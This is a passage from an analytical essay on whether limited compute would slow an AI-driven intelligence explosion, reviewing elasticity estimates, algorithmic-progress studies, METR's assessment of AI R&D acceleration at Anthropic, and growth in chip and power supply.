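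### Four laboratories, two answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) replaced the borrowed number with one based on AI companies. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering various years between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on prices. A company that minimises its costs will use more of whichever input becomes relatively cheaper, and the size of its response reveals σ:

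$$\ln\frac{K}{L}=\sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{r}+\text{constant}$$

Here *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of a unit of compute. Suppose the wage doubles relative to the price of compute. If the company then uses four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. If it uses 1.4 times as much, σ is about 0.5, and if it uses the same amount, σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which suggested that labour and compute could easily replace each other. But useful experiments may have to grow as models do, so the researchers made a second estimate, replacing research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. This gave a σ of −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

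The same purchases can support both answers, as an invented company shows. Over some years, the price of computation falls to a tenth while pay stays the same. The company's largest training run grows a hundredfold, and so does its research compute per employee. On the first assumption, compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to labour and the company responds by using a hundred times as much per employee, which gives σ = 2. On the second, each frontier experiment needs a hundred times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. Yet the company runs as many experiments per employee as before, as if nothing could replace them, which gives σ = 0.

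Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the estimate that uses raw compute and the one that accounts for the size of training runs. In favour of the second, they note that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the result, but it changes the result completely. However, they have better data for the first.

The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments at each company constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also helps explain why the second version fits the data so closely, because that version uses training compute to predict research compute per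 employee, and research compute was itself calculated as a third of training compute.

A wrong ratio would not affect the estimates of σ if the true ratio had stayed the same over the years, but there are signs that it has changed. At the Allen Institute for AI, development took about as much compute as final training in an earlier project, but more than four times as much for Olmo 3. If the ratio changed in a similar way at the companies in the sample, both estimates could be wrong.

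The other data are rough too. Headcounts include people in operations and product work, much of the pay data comes from job postings and salary websites, and the chip prices rely on guesses about which chips each company used. The method also assumes that companies could buy as much compute as they wanted at the going price. Like the manufacturing studies, it treats all labour as alike, so it can't show to what extent smarter researchers could get by with fewer experiments.

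If σ is above 1, an intelligence explosion is possible with a fixed amount of compute, as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu find that an explosion happens only if ideas get *easier* to find as algorithms improve. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have set one off without AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

Davidson's point about tests needing less compute would weaken this conclusion if raw compute is what matters, because better algorithms would then let the same research compute run more tests. It doesn't help if tests have to keep pace with frontier models, though a company could stop making its largest models more capable for a while and use the gains to run more tests. It would then be relying on its findings still holding for more capable models.

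### Improvements that appear at large scale

Whether experiments must grow along with frontier models depends on whether researchers can recognise good ideas in small ones. Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions responsible. They took a small modern model, changed or removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

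Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an older design. Multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements overlap, and forecasts that multiply them will be too high. Published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into units and a design called mixture of experts bring the total to about 76, which still leaves a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

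Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes and attribute most of the gain in computing efficiency to two changes. The first was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, a type of network previously in wide use for text. To match a transformer, an LSTM needed about eight times as much compute at a modest level of performance and 29 times as much at a better level. If the transformer's advantage keeps growing with scale up to the training runs of 2023, the switch cut the compute needed for those runs by a factor of 352. The second change, in how companies divide compute between a larger model and more training text, cut it by a further factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes make up 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues account for.

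This matters for forecasts because growth in compute can look like progress in algorithms. Suppose a new design is five times as efficient as an old one in small runs, and its advantage doubles whenever the runs become ten times larger. A company that makes its runs a hundred times larger will then measure a twentyfold advantage. Algorithmic efficiency will seem to have quadrupled, even though nobody has invented anything new. The advantage will stop growing if the company stops enlarging its runs.

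The choice of comparison can even determine whether researchers measure any progress at all. In one example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models gains about 63% a year in efficiency when they compare it with LSTMs. When they compare it with ordinary transformers, the same series is twice as efficient at every size, so it shows no gain over time.

A shortage of compute could therefore slow software progress in two ways. It would stop companies from getting the full benefit of designs they already have, and it would make new ones harder to find, because an idea that looks modest or even harmful in a small test might be the best one at full scale. No amount of extra labour would fix the first problem. Whether it would fix the second is less clear, and the two changes that Gundlach and colleagues rely on support different answers.

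The transformer was already well ahead in the small experiments, so a small test would have picked the right design and only underestimated how good it was. The other change, a new rule for dividing compute between model size and text, looks harder to find with small tests. The old rule, from a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, works about as well as the new one within the range they tested, and the difference shows up only in larger runs. But later researchers traced the mistake partly to avoidable choices, such as leaving some of the model's adjustable values out of the count. More careful researchers might have found the better rule without more chips.

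The figure of 352 also rests on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the scaling experiments had fewer than 30 million adjustable values, and the 2023 runs used many orders of magnitude more compute than these experiments. A small error in the LSTM's trend would change the result a lot, and researchers have spent far less effort finding the best settings for large LSTMs than for large transformers. The study stops in 2023, so it leaves out recent gains from reinforcement learning. Apart from the two big changes, the improvements it tested gave about the same gains at every size. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to do research with small experiments, although these gains were small.

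### A model with plenty of labour and no experiments

If most past progress depended on scale, estimates of how fast efficiency would improve on fixed chips have to come down. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the efficiency gain that didn't depend on scale was only about 2.6-fold over eleven years, or 9% a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, includes a rate of this size among four estimates of efficiency growth, and finds that uncertainty about that growth matters more than uncertainty about any other number in his model.

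His model divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Neither can replace the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

Tadepalli keeps σ below 1 throughout, yet an explosion remains possible. In his model σ measures how easily work on one research task replaces work on another, and the ceiling on research depends on how many tasks still need people. If AI can do a share *a* of the tasks and has unlimited compute to do them with, total research output is

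$$\frac{L}{(1-a)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

where *L* is now the human staff alone. With *a* at 0.9 and σ at 0, this is ten times what the staff could produce alone, as in Amdahl's law. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's main assumption, it is about 370 times. As AI takes over more tasks, the ceiling keeps rising.

To find out whether both kinds of progress are fast enough, he divides the growth of each by the growth of research staff, which is about 0.86 a year on a logarithmic scale. Efficiency grows at 0.92, so its return is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. Capability can't be observed directly, so he infers it from METR's time horizons, using the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to work out how much of the remaining work AI can take on as its horizon lengthens. After he removes the part of the growth that came from more compute, the return on capability is 3.45.

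Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations that draw on the range of published estimates. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning σ would remove only 2%.

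We can infer little from that last number about whether labour can replace experiments, because the model contains no experiments, and its only compute is inference compute for running AI researchers. Tadepalli states that it leaves out training compute and experimental compute, and that experimental compute is potentially one of the biggest obstacles to an explosion. If some part of research needs chips for tests, and better software can't reduce that need, compute again limits progress even when AI can do all the thinking. His results are best read as a test of whether AI labour could grow fast enough if it always had enough experiments to work on. On current data, the chance that it could is close to 50%.

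### Testing substitution directly

More modelling of old data is unlikely to resolve this question. The natural next step is to vary the inputs deliberately and measure the output. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each achieves. They also want more experiments on how often algorithms that work in small runs fail in large ones.

A fuller trial would vary labour as well as compute, with some teams getting more researchers, some more chips, some both and some neither. If doubling labour did nothing unless chips doubled too, σ would be near zero. But a trial of this size could only rule out extremes. In the table, doubling labour raises output by 40% when the ceiling is 32 and by 41% when there is no ceiling, a difference too small for any realistic trial to detect. With ten times the labour, output rises by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2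 depending on the ceiling, and those differences would be easier to detect. No company will give a team ten times the staff for an experiment, but a company could give an AI agent ten or even a thousand times the budget for thinking while keeping its budget for tests fixed.

Companies could also ask the managers who divide money between people and chips how many researchers a team would need to make up for losing half its chips. On the assumptions behind the table, the team would need twice as many at σ = 1 and about 2.6 times as many at σ = 0.71, while no number would be enough at σ = 0.5. Managers would be guessing, especially about situations far from any they have worked in, but they know things about their projects that outsiders can't learn from headcounts and chip prices. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for something simpler, the shares of their research spending that go to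 people, data, experiments and running AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu could have used those shares instead of their one-third assumption.

METR compared people and AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun to estimate the expenditure horizon, the budget above which people are better value than agents. It included experiments in the agents' costs. Six models started from the March 2026 record. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100 chips for its tests.

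GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that was still there when measured again. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly half of these gains and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 worth of labour into the contest.

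The horizons depend heavily on the cost of human work. METR estimates this at $2,500 for each 1% improvement, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's analysis of the code, but considers the figure very uncertain. If the true cost were $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120. If it were $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400.

The way people and agents used their budgets is better evidence on substitution. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. The two contributors had set 25 records between them, and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all of theirs. They had put about 140 hours of work into just six of those records, worth $21,000 at METR's assumed wage. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." So people got more improvement with far fewer tests, which is what proponents of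 the software view expect of good researchers. But the agents may not have needed so many tests. METR had given them constant access to the chips and thinks they used the chips inefficiently. It expects that a better set-up would cut the cost without raising the best speed the agents reached.

Newer models may waste less effort. The Decoder notes that METR didn't test Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says spends less effort on dead ends than its predecessor.

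The contest is a favourable case for labour, however, because a contributor can test an idea in under two minutes on eight chips. According to METR, verifying a change to a frontier model's pretraining may take millions of dollars of compute. People who think compute will limit progress expect a shortage of these expensive tests. To find out whether labour can replace them, somebody would have to compare researchers on a problem where a single test uses a large part of the budget.

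## What measurements inside AI companies show

The most expensive AI experiments happen inside companies, and outsiders rarely learn the results. Anthropic let METR examine its research from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

The blogger thezvi quotes the assessment at length. Anthropic showed METR test scores for unreleased models, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, figures for training compute and headcount, its spending on AI agents, and internal staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic held back a few items that it considered too sensitive. In exchange for access, Anthropic could delete any non-public information from the report of about 100 pages. METR discloses that Anthropic deleted most of the evidence for METR's conclusions.

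### A doubling of the pace

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to passages that thezvi quotes, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, which also draws on the deleted evidence, judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if progress were actually 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

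The result depends partly on models that the public can't use. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that three of these finished training between July and October 2026. Thezvi concedes that, based on released models alone, one could argue that capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

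METR gives reasons why the estimate might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, and progress on messier work may have sped up less. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast.

METR attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers this number very uncertain. If Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20, AI would account for 8 of the extra 10 points. METR thinks other causes played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. The evidence for the 80% estimate is among the material that Anthropic deleted, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

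METR is more confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It also saw no sign that algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would become a serious bottleneck within twelve months. However, it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

### Training compute was still growing

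A company can speed up without faster growth in compute and still depend on compute. Suppose five of the original 10 points a year came from larger training runs and five from better software. If software now contributes 15 points and training runs still contribute five, the total has doubled while compute kept growing at the same rate. But if Anthropic stopped adding chips, it would lose the five points from larger training runs. It might also lose much of the 15, because its software research has also used a growing supply of chips to run experiments and AI agents.

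METR's finding about the cause covers only training compute. AI agents run on inference compute, so a company that uses many more of them uses more chips for research even if its training runs grow at the usual rate. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If something similar happened at Anthropic, part of the acceleration that METR credits to AI also came from extra compute.

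The result does count against the most extreme version of the compute view. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, where experiments are the only input to research, the pace of progress can double only if compute grows twice as fast. The growth of Anthropic's training compute evidently didn't speed up that much. A defender of the model would have to argue that experimental compute grew much faster than training compute, or that the benchmark scores exaggerate the change.

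The finding is much weaker evidence for a software intelligence explosion, because METR observed a company whose stock of chips was growing. Its forecast of no serious bottleneck presumably also assumes that Anthropic will keep adding chips.

### How strong the feedback loop would have to be

Seven weeks before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI's contribution to its own development was already strong enough to sustain acceleration without more chips or staff. They rewrote their condition for acceleration as a product of three numbers:

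$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The fraction is the return to research, defined here as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The term *ε*\_{R,C} measures how much research effort rises when AI models become more capable, and *ε*\_{C,A} measures how much more capable the models become when algorithms improve.

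They put the return to research at 1 because they assumed that efficiency and effort had both tripled each year (ln 3 / ln 3). To estimate how much better algorithms raise capability, they compared the ECI scores of many models with the compute used to train them. The slope was about 6.5, so doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2). They assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.

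The remaining quantity is how much research effort increases as models improve. With a return of 1, a company needs twice the research effort to double its efficiency again in the same time. If the last doubling made its models 4.5 ECI points better, that improvement has to double its research effort to keep the same pace. The threshold is therefore 1/6.5, or roughly 15% more research effort for every ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so moving Anthropic's researchers to the newer model would have to raise the company's research productivity by about 15%.

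To estimate the actual response, Cunningham and colleagues went back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and spreading that gain over 16 points gives

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16}\approx 0.09$$

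or about 9% a point. To meet the threshold, productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold over the same 16 points. Multiplying the three numbers gives a loop strength of about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that 9% is an average and that the response has probably been rising. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

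### The weakest numbers in the estimate

The response of research effort is the least certain of the three numbers. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it, and the fourfold gain comes from a staff survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question the staff were given and how long they spent answering it. METR had similar doubts about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its sample size, its framing of the questions, and earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be about 4% a point.

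Records of finished work are an alternative to surveys, but estimating productivity from them requires assumptions about the work. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if a line of code is as useful and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. But agents may write longer code than people do, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

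Even an accurate measure of researchers' productivity would overstate the growth of research effort, because research also needs chips for experiments. If labour and experiments have equal weight and the number of experiments stays the same, making researchers four times as productive only doubles research effort. The response then falls from 9% per point to about 4%.

Cunningham and colleagues use company budgets as another way to estimate the response. They multiply the value of a more capable AI researcher by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Older estimates imply that one ECI point is worth about 15% to 30% more copies of the same researcher. At 30%, a company would have to spend half its research budget on AI researchers to reach the threshold, and at 15% even its whole budget would fall just short.

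OpenAI's 100-fold rise doesn't show where a leading company stands, because OpenAI didn't publish the starting share. Assuming that compute takes two thirds of research spending, as Ho and Whitfill guess, and using the upper figure for the value of capability, each ECI point would add 0.2% to research effort if coding inference rose to 1% of research compute, and 10% if it rose to 50%. The budget method also relies on companies being able to buy all the chips they want, and the estimates of what capability is worth come from two studies of different tasks and older models.

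The return to research is uncertain too, because researchers disagree about how fast algorithms improve. If research effort triples each year, the published estimates of efficiency growth imply very different thresholds:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | pretraining at small scale | 0.37 | 42% |
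| 2.5-fold | pretraining at frontier scale | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | pretraining | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | all stages of development | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | all stages of development | 2.1 | 7% |

The estimated response of 9% exceeds the threshold only in the last row. That row deserves serious consideration because it counts improvements from every stage of development, but some of those improvements may have depended on increasingly large training runs. For a company with a fixed stock of chips, the small-scale figure may be a better guide, and it gives a threshold far above 9%.

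Cunningham and colleagues consider the slope of 6.5 the best measured of the three numbers, but it depends on a better algorithm being worth as much as the extra compute it replaces. If algorithms have improved mainly for very large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the slope measures how capability rises with more chips, and better algorithms on the same chips might raise it less.

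### A loop too weak to explode can still double the pace

METR's result may look like evidence that the calibration was too low, but the two are compatible. The same equations imply that if chips and staff keep growing at their usual rates, feedback eventually multiplies the pace of progress by

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

where *s* is the loop strength, the product of the three numbers in the calibration. With *s* at 0.5, ten points of progress from chips and human research make the AI systems good enough to add another five. Those five add 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20. The pace doubles, then stays at the new level unless chips or staff grow faster, and it would fall if both stopped growing. At the calibrated strength of 0.56, the pace would eventually rise 2.3-fold, well within METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

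This agreement doesn't rule out a loop strong enough for an explosion, because the formula holds only when *s* is below 1. With *s* above 1, the pace would also reach twice the old rate, but it would then keep climbing. METR compared one year with the period before it, and that single comparison can't distinguish a pace that will settle at the new level from one that will keep rising. The difference should show in later models. If the pace reached three and then four times the old rate while compute grew as before, the case for *s* above 1 would be much stronger.

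METR's result also makes the calibration harder to update. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort gives the return to research only while both grow steadily. Cunningham and colleagues warned that this condition would probably fail if self-improvement took hold, and it seems to have failed at a company whose pace has just doubled.

### How much more productive researchers must be

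Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's result to estimate how much AI is helping Anthropic's researchers. She is now at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the full version. Part of overall progress comes from larger training runs, and that part hasn't sped up, so she estimates that software progress must be 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. She widens this range to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

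Cotra gives labour and experiments equal weight in software progress, so the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in progress. Software progress that is two to three times faster therefore requires four to nine times as much labour. She also argues that faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so by now researchers may need to be about ten times as productive to keep up the new pace. By this she means that each researcher would in effect have ten working days for every day that passes, which she thinks Anthropic couldn't have matched by hiring any number of people.

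In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, Anthropic's staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as they would be without AI. Cotra finds the agreement with her own figure striking. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't carry over fully to the company. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on her assumptions. For instance, if software progress is twice as fast rather than three times as fast, the required gain in labour before her last adjustment drops from ninefold to fourfold.

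Her assumption about how easily labour can replace experiments also matters. If the elasticity of substitution were as low as the lowest of the common estimates, and the two inputs started with equal weight, extra labour could at most double the pace of software progress on a given supply of experiments. Tripling the pace would then require faster growth in experimental compute. METR's result is therefore some evidence against those estimates, provided that METR is right about AI's contribution.

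Even a tenfold gain in labour leaves the average response below the threshold in the calibration. If labour has half the weight, that gain raises research effort about 3.2-fold, an average of 7% per point over 16 ECI points. The newest internal models are presumably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would make the average even lower.

The latest step may have been larger. According to The Indian Express, the 12-fold figure is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If productivity really doubled and labour has half the weight, research effort rose by about 41%. That would exceed the threshold if the newer model scored less than about 2.3 points above Mythos 5. Two Slack polls can't establish this, but they illustrate how a loop that is weak on average could become self-sustaining without the change being visible in the average.

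### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if its overall progress is, or is about to be, twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI rather than more compute is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that the company has already met it.

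The published numbers are not conclusive. METR compared the current pace with an earlier period's average rate, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, as METR thinks possible, the gain over the fastest earlier rate would be smaller than 1.9-fold. But METR also based its judgement on evidence that Cotra and other outsiders can't see.

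METR disagreed with Anthropic about models from the summer too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration at the time.

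Both organisations have interests in the matter. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down. METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, as KSL notes. Cunningham, the calibration's lead author, works at METR, so the calibration and the assessment don't come from fully separate groups.

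METR's result surprised people who follow the question closely. thezvi reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues note that in a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave 8%. METR's central estimate is below a tripling, but it came three years before 2029.

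Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the extrapolation requires each gain in capability to speed up research more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and the calibration puts Anthropic below that threshold on average.

On the day METR published, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that the company planned to release its own analysis of the pace of progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its safety policy. The most useful figures would be the share of research spending that goes on running AI agents and the growth of experimental compute since October 2025. If experimental compute has grown no faster since then than it did before, that would rule out the most obvious way extra chips could explain the acceleration.

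A company could also measure the feedback directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model raises productivity. Anthropic could, for example, give some research teams its newest model and leave others on the previous one for a month, with the same number of chips for each team. If the newer model were three ECI points better, research output would have to rise by about half to reach the threshold. Research output is hard to score over a single month, but the trial would measure the effect of a better model with compute held fixed, which staff surveys and benchmark trends cannot isolate.

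## How fast the supply of compute can grow

Anthropic doubled its pace of progress while its stock of chips kept growing. If the stock grew more slowly, compute could become the limit, and how long that lasted would depend on factories, power stations and investors.

Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That average includes a surge in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter had grown about sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will slow towards 2.5-fold a year. Growth may have slowed further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

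Better chips account for the smaller part of the growth in compute. Computation per dollar rises about 32% a year, doubling about every 2.5 years, so buyers who want to add 2.5 times as much capacity each year as the year before have to spend about 1.9 times as much. The supply of compute can keep growing at its recent pace only if spending nearly doubles every year and manufacturers can make enough chips to meet that demand.

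### From chip designs to power stations

Design limits the number of chips least, because a finished design can be used for millions of them. It mainly affects how much computing a dollar buys. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia's 2022 H100 cost six times as much as its 2016 P100 but did 17 times as much computation per dollar. A doubling every 2.5 years would have given only about five times as much. Part of the difference probably comes from lower precision, since a chip does roughly twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. Designers have used up most of this easy gain, because common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and can hardly shrink further. New generations also take time. Nvidia's B200 first appears in Epoch AI's sales data for late 2024, and the later Rubin had no recorded sales by July 2026.

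One manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest features on silicon. TSMC is investing in factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but factories take years to build. Until the new ones open, TSMC can raise output of AI chips mainly by getting more from its existing factories or by making fewer chips for other products.

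AI chips rely on high-bandwidth memory to supply their processors with data. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it, and Epoch AI considers it perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025. A Micron executive said in December 2025 that the gap between demand and supply was the worst in 25 years. By May 2026, memory made up nearly two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The three companies also make memory for phones, cars and games consoles, and can shift some of that production to AI, but after that they need new factories too.

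Memory also affects how well chips perform different tasks. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the capacity for raw computation grew 2.6-fold. The measure for agents accounts for memory and the connections between chips. If experiments depend more on raw computation than agents do, the supply of AI research labour could grow faster than the capacity to run experiments, even without better algorithms.

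Data centres take less time to build than chip factories. Colossus 1, a SpaceX site, held the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 and 200,000 by February 2025. Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for power capacity has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Power has grown more slowly because newer chips do more computing per watt.

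*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolated from past growth that the leading system of 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts (GW) of power. Epoch AI estimates that one site Amazon built for Anthropic, in New Carlisle, already has about 1.1 GW of power and $35 billion in capital costs. If the record for power capacity kept doubling every ten months from there, it would pass 9 GW in about two and a half years, ahead of the extrapolation. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, a 9 GW site would cost nearly $290 billion.

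By late 2025 the world's AI data centres could draw tens of gigawatts of electricity, comparable to peak demand in the state of New York. Chips have become more efficient, but the power they use per dollar of their price has stayed roughly flat, so if spending on chips rises 1.9-fold a year, the power that each year's new chips need rises about as fast. Large power stations and transmission lines usually take years to plan and build. A company can avoid some of the wait by generating electricity on site, but otherwise it may not have enough power to run the chips it owns.

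Spending can grow faster than any of this, as long as investors expect AI to earn the money back. The large cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 1.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Spending on AI chips seems to have grown faster, so chips have probably taken a rising share of these budgets, and that share can't rise indefinitely. At the leading AI developers that publish enough detail, chips and the computing time to run them already account for 54% to 62% of total spending, so none of these companies could double its compute just by shifting the rest of its budget.

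### Three feedback loops

AI could help expand the supply of compute. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe three loops through which better AI leads to still better AI. They estimate how likely each loop, once fully automated, is to make progress accelerate by itself, and how far it could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits.

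| Loop | What AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | research at AI companies | about 3 months to train a new model | about 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | research at chip designers and manufacturers | many months to adapt factories and make new chips | about 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | all the labour of building and running chip factories | years to build factories | about 80% | 10⁵-fold, using energy on Earth |

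These delays matter even if every loop is strong. Software that doubled in efficiency every three months would improve 16-fold in a year, while chip output that doubled every three years would grow by only 26%.

The two hardware loops would probably also start later. Specialists outside the AI companies hold much of the knowledge behind chip technology and pass it on to apprentices. Chip research involves more kinds of tasks than software research, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Building and running factories requires capable robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

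Forethought nevertheless gives the slowest loop the best chance of accelerating. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots, so any improvement in the robots themselves makes the loop accelerate, provided raw materials don't run short. For chip technology, Forethought argues from history. Each doubling of total research effort on hardware has led to roughly five doublings of computation per dollar. That effort included laboratories and equipment as well as people, so more thinking alone would achieve less.

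Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and 90% for all three loops. They call these numbers very rough and exclude obstacles such as regulation and war. The estimate for chip production also assumes robots that can do all the work, which nobody has yet, so it is little help in predicting how quickly a shortage would end in the next few years.

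In one scenario they find plausible, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and progress can't accelerate further until the hardware loops take effect. In another, software progress never accelerates on its own, and overall progress starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 before the combined loops speed it up. In both, compute would limit progress temporarily, for years rather than months.

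### When revenue buys compute

Companies can get more chips without robots if AI earns enough money to buy them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with technological loops, in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. In this model, growth accelerates if the two kinds of loop together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, even if neither kind would do so alone.

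The formula for the effect of a single loop on the pace of progress extends to two. If effective compute would grow at the rate *p* without either loop, a software loop of strength *s*₁ and an economic loop of strength *s*₂ raise its growth rate to

$$\frac{p}{1-s_1-s_2}$$

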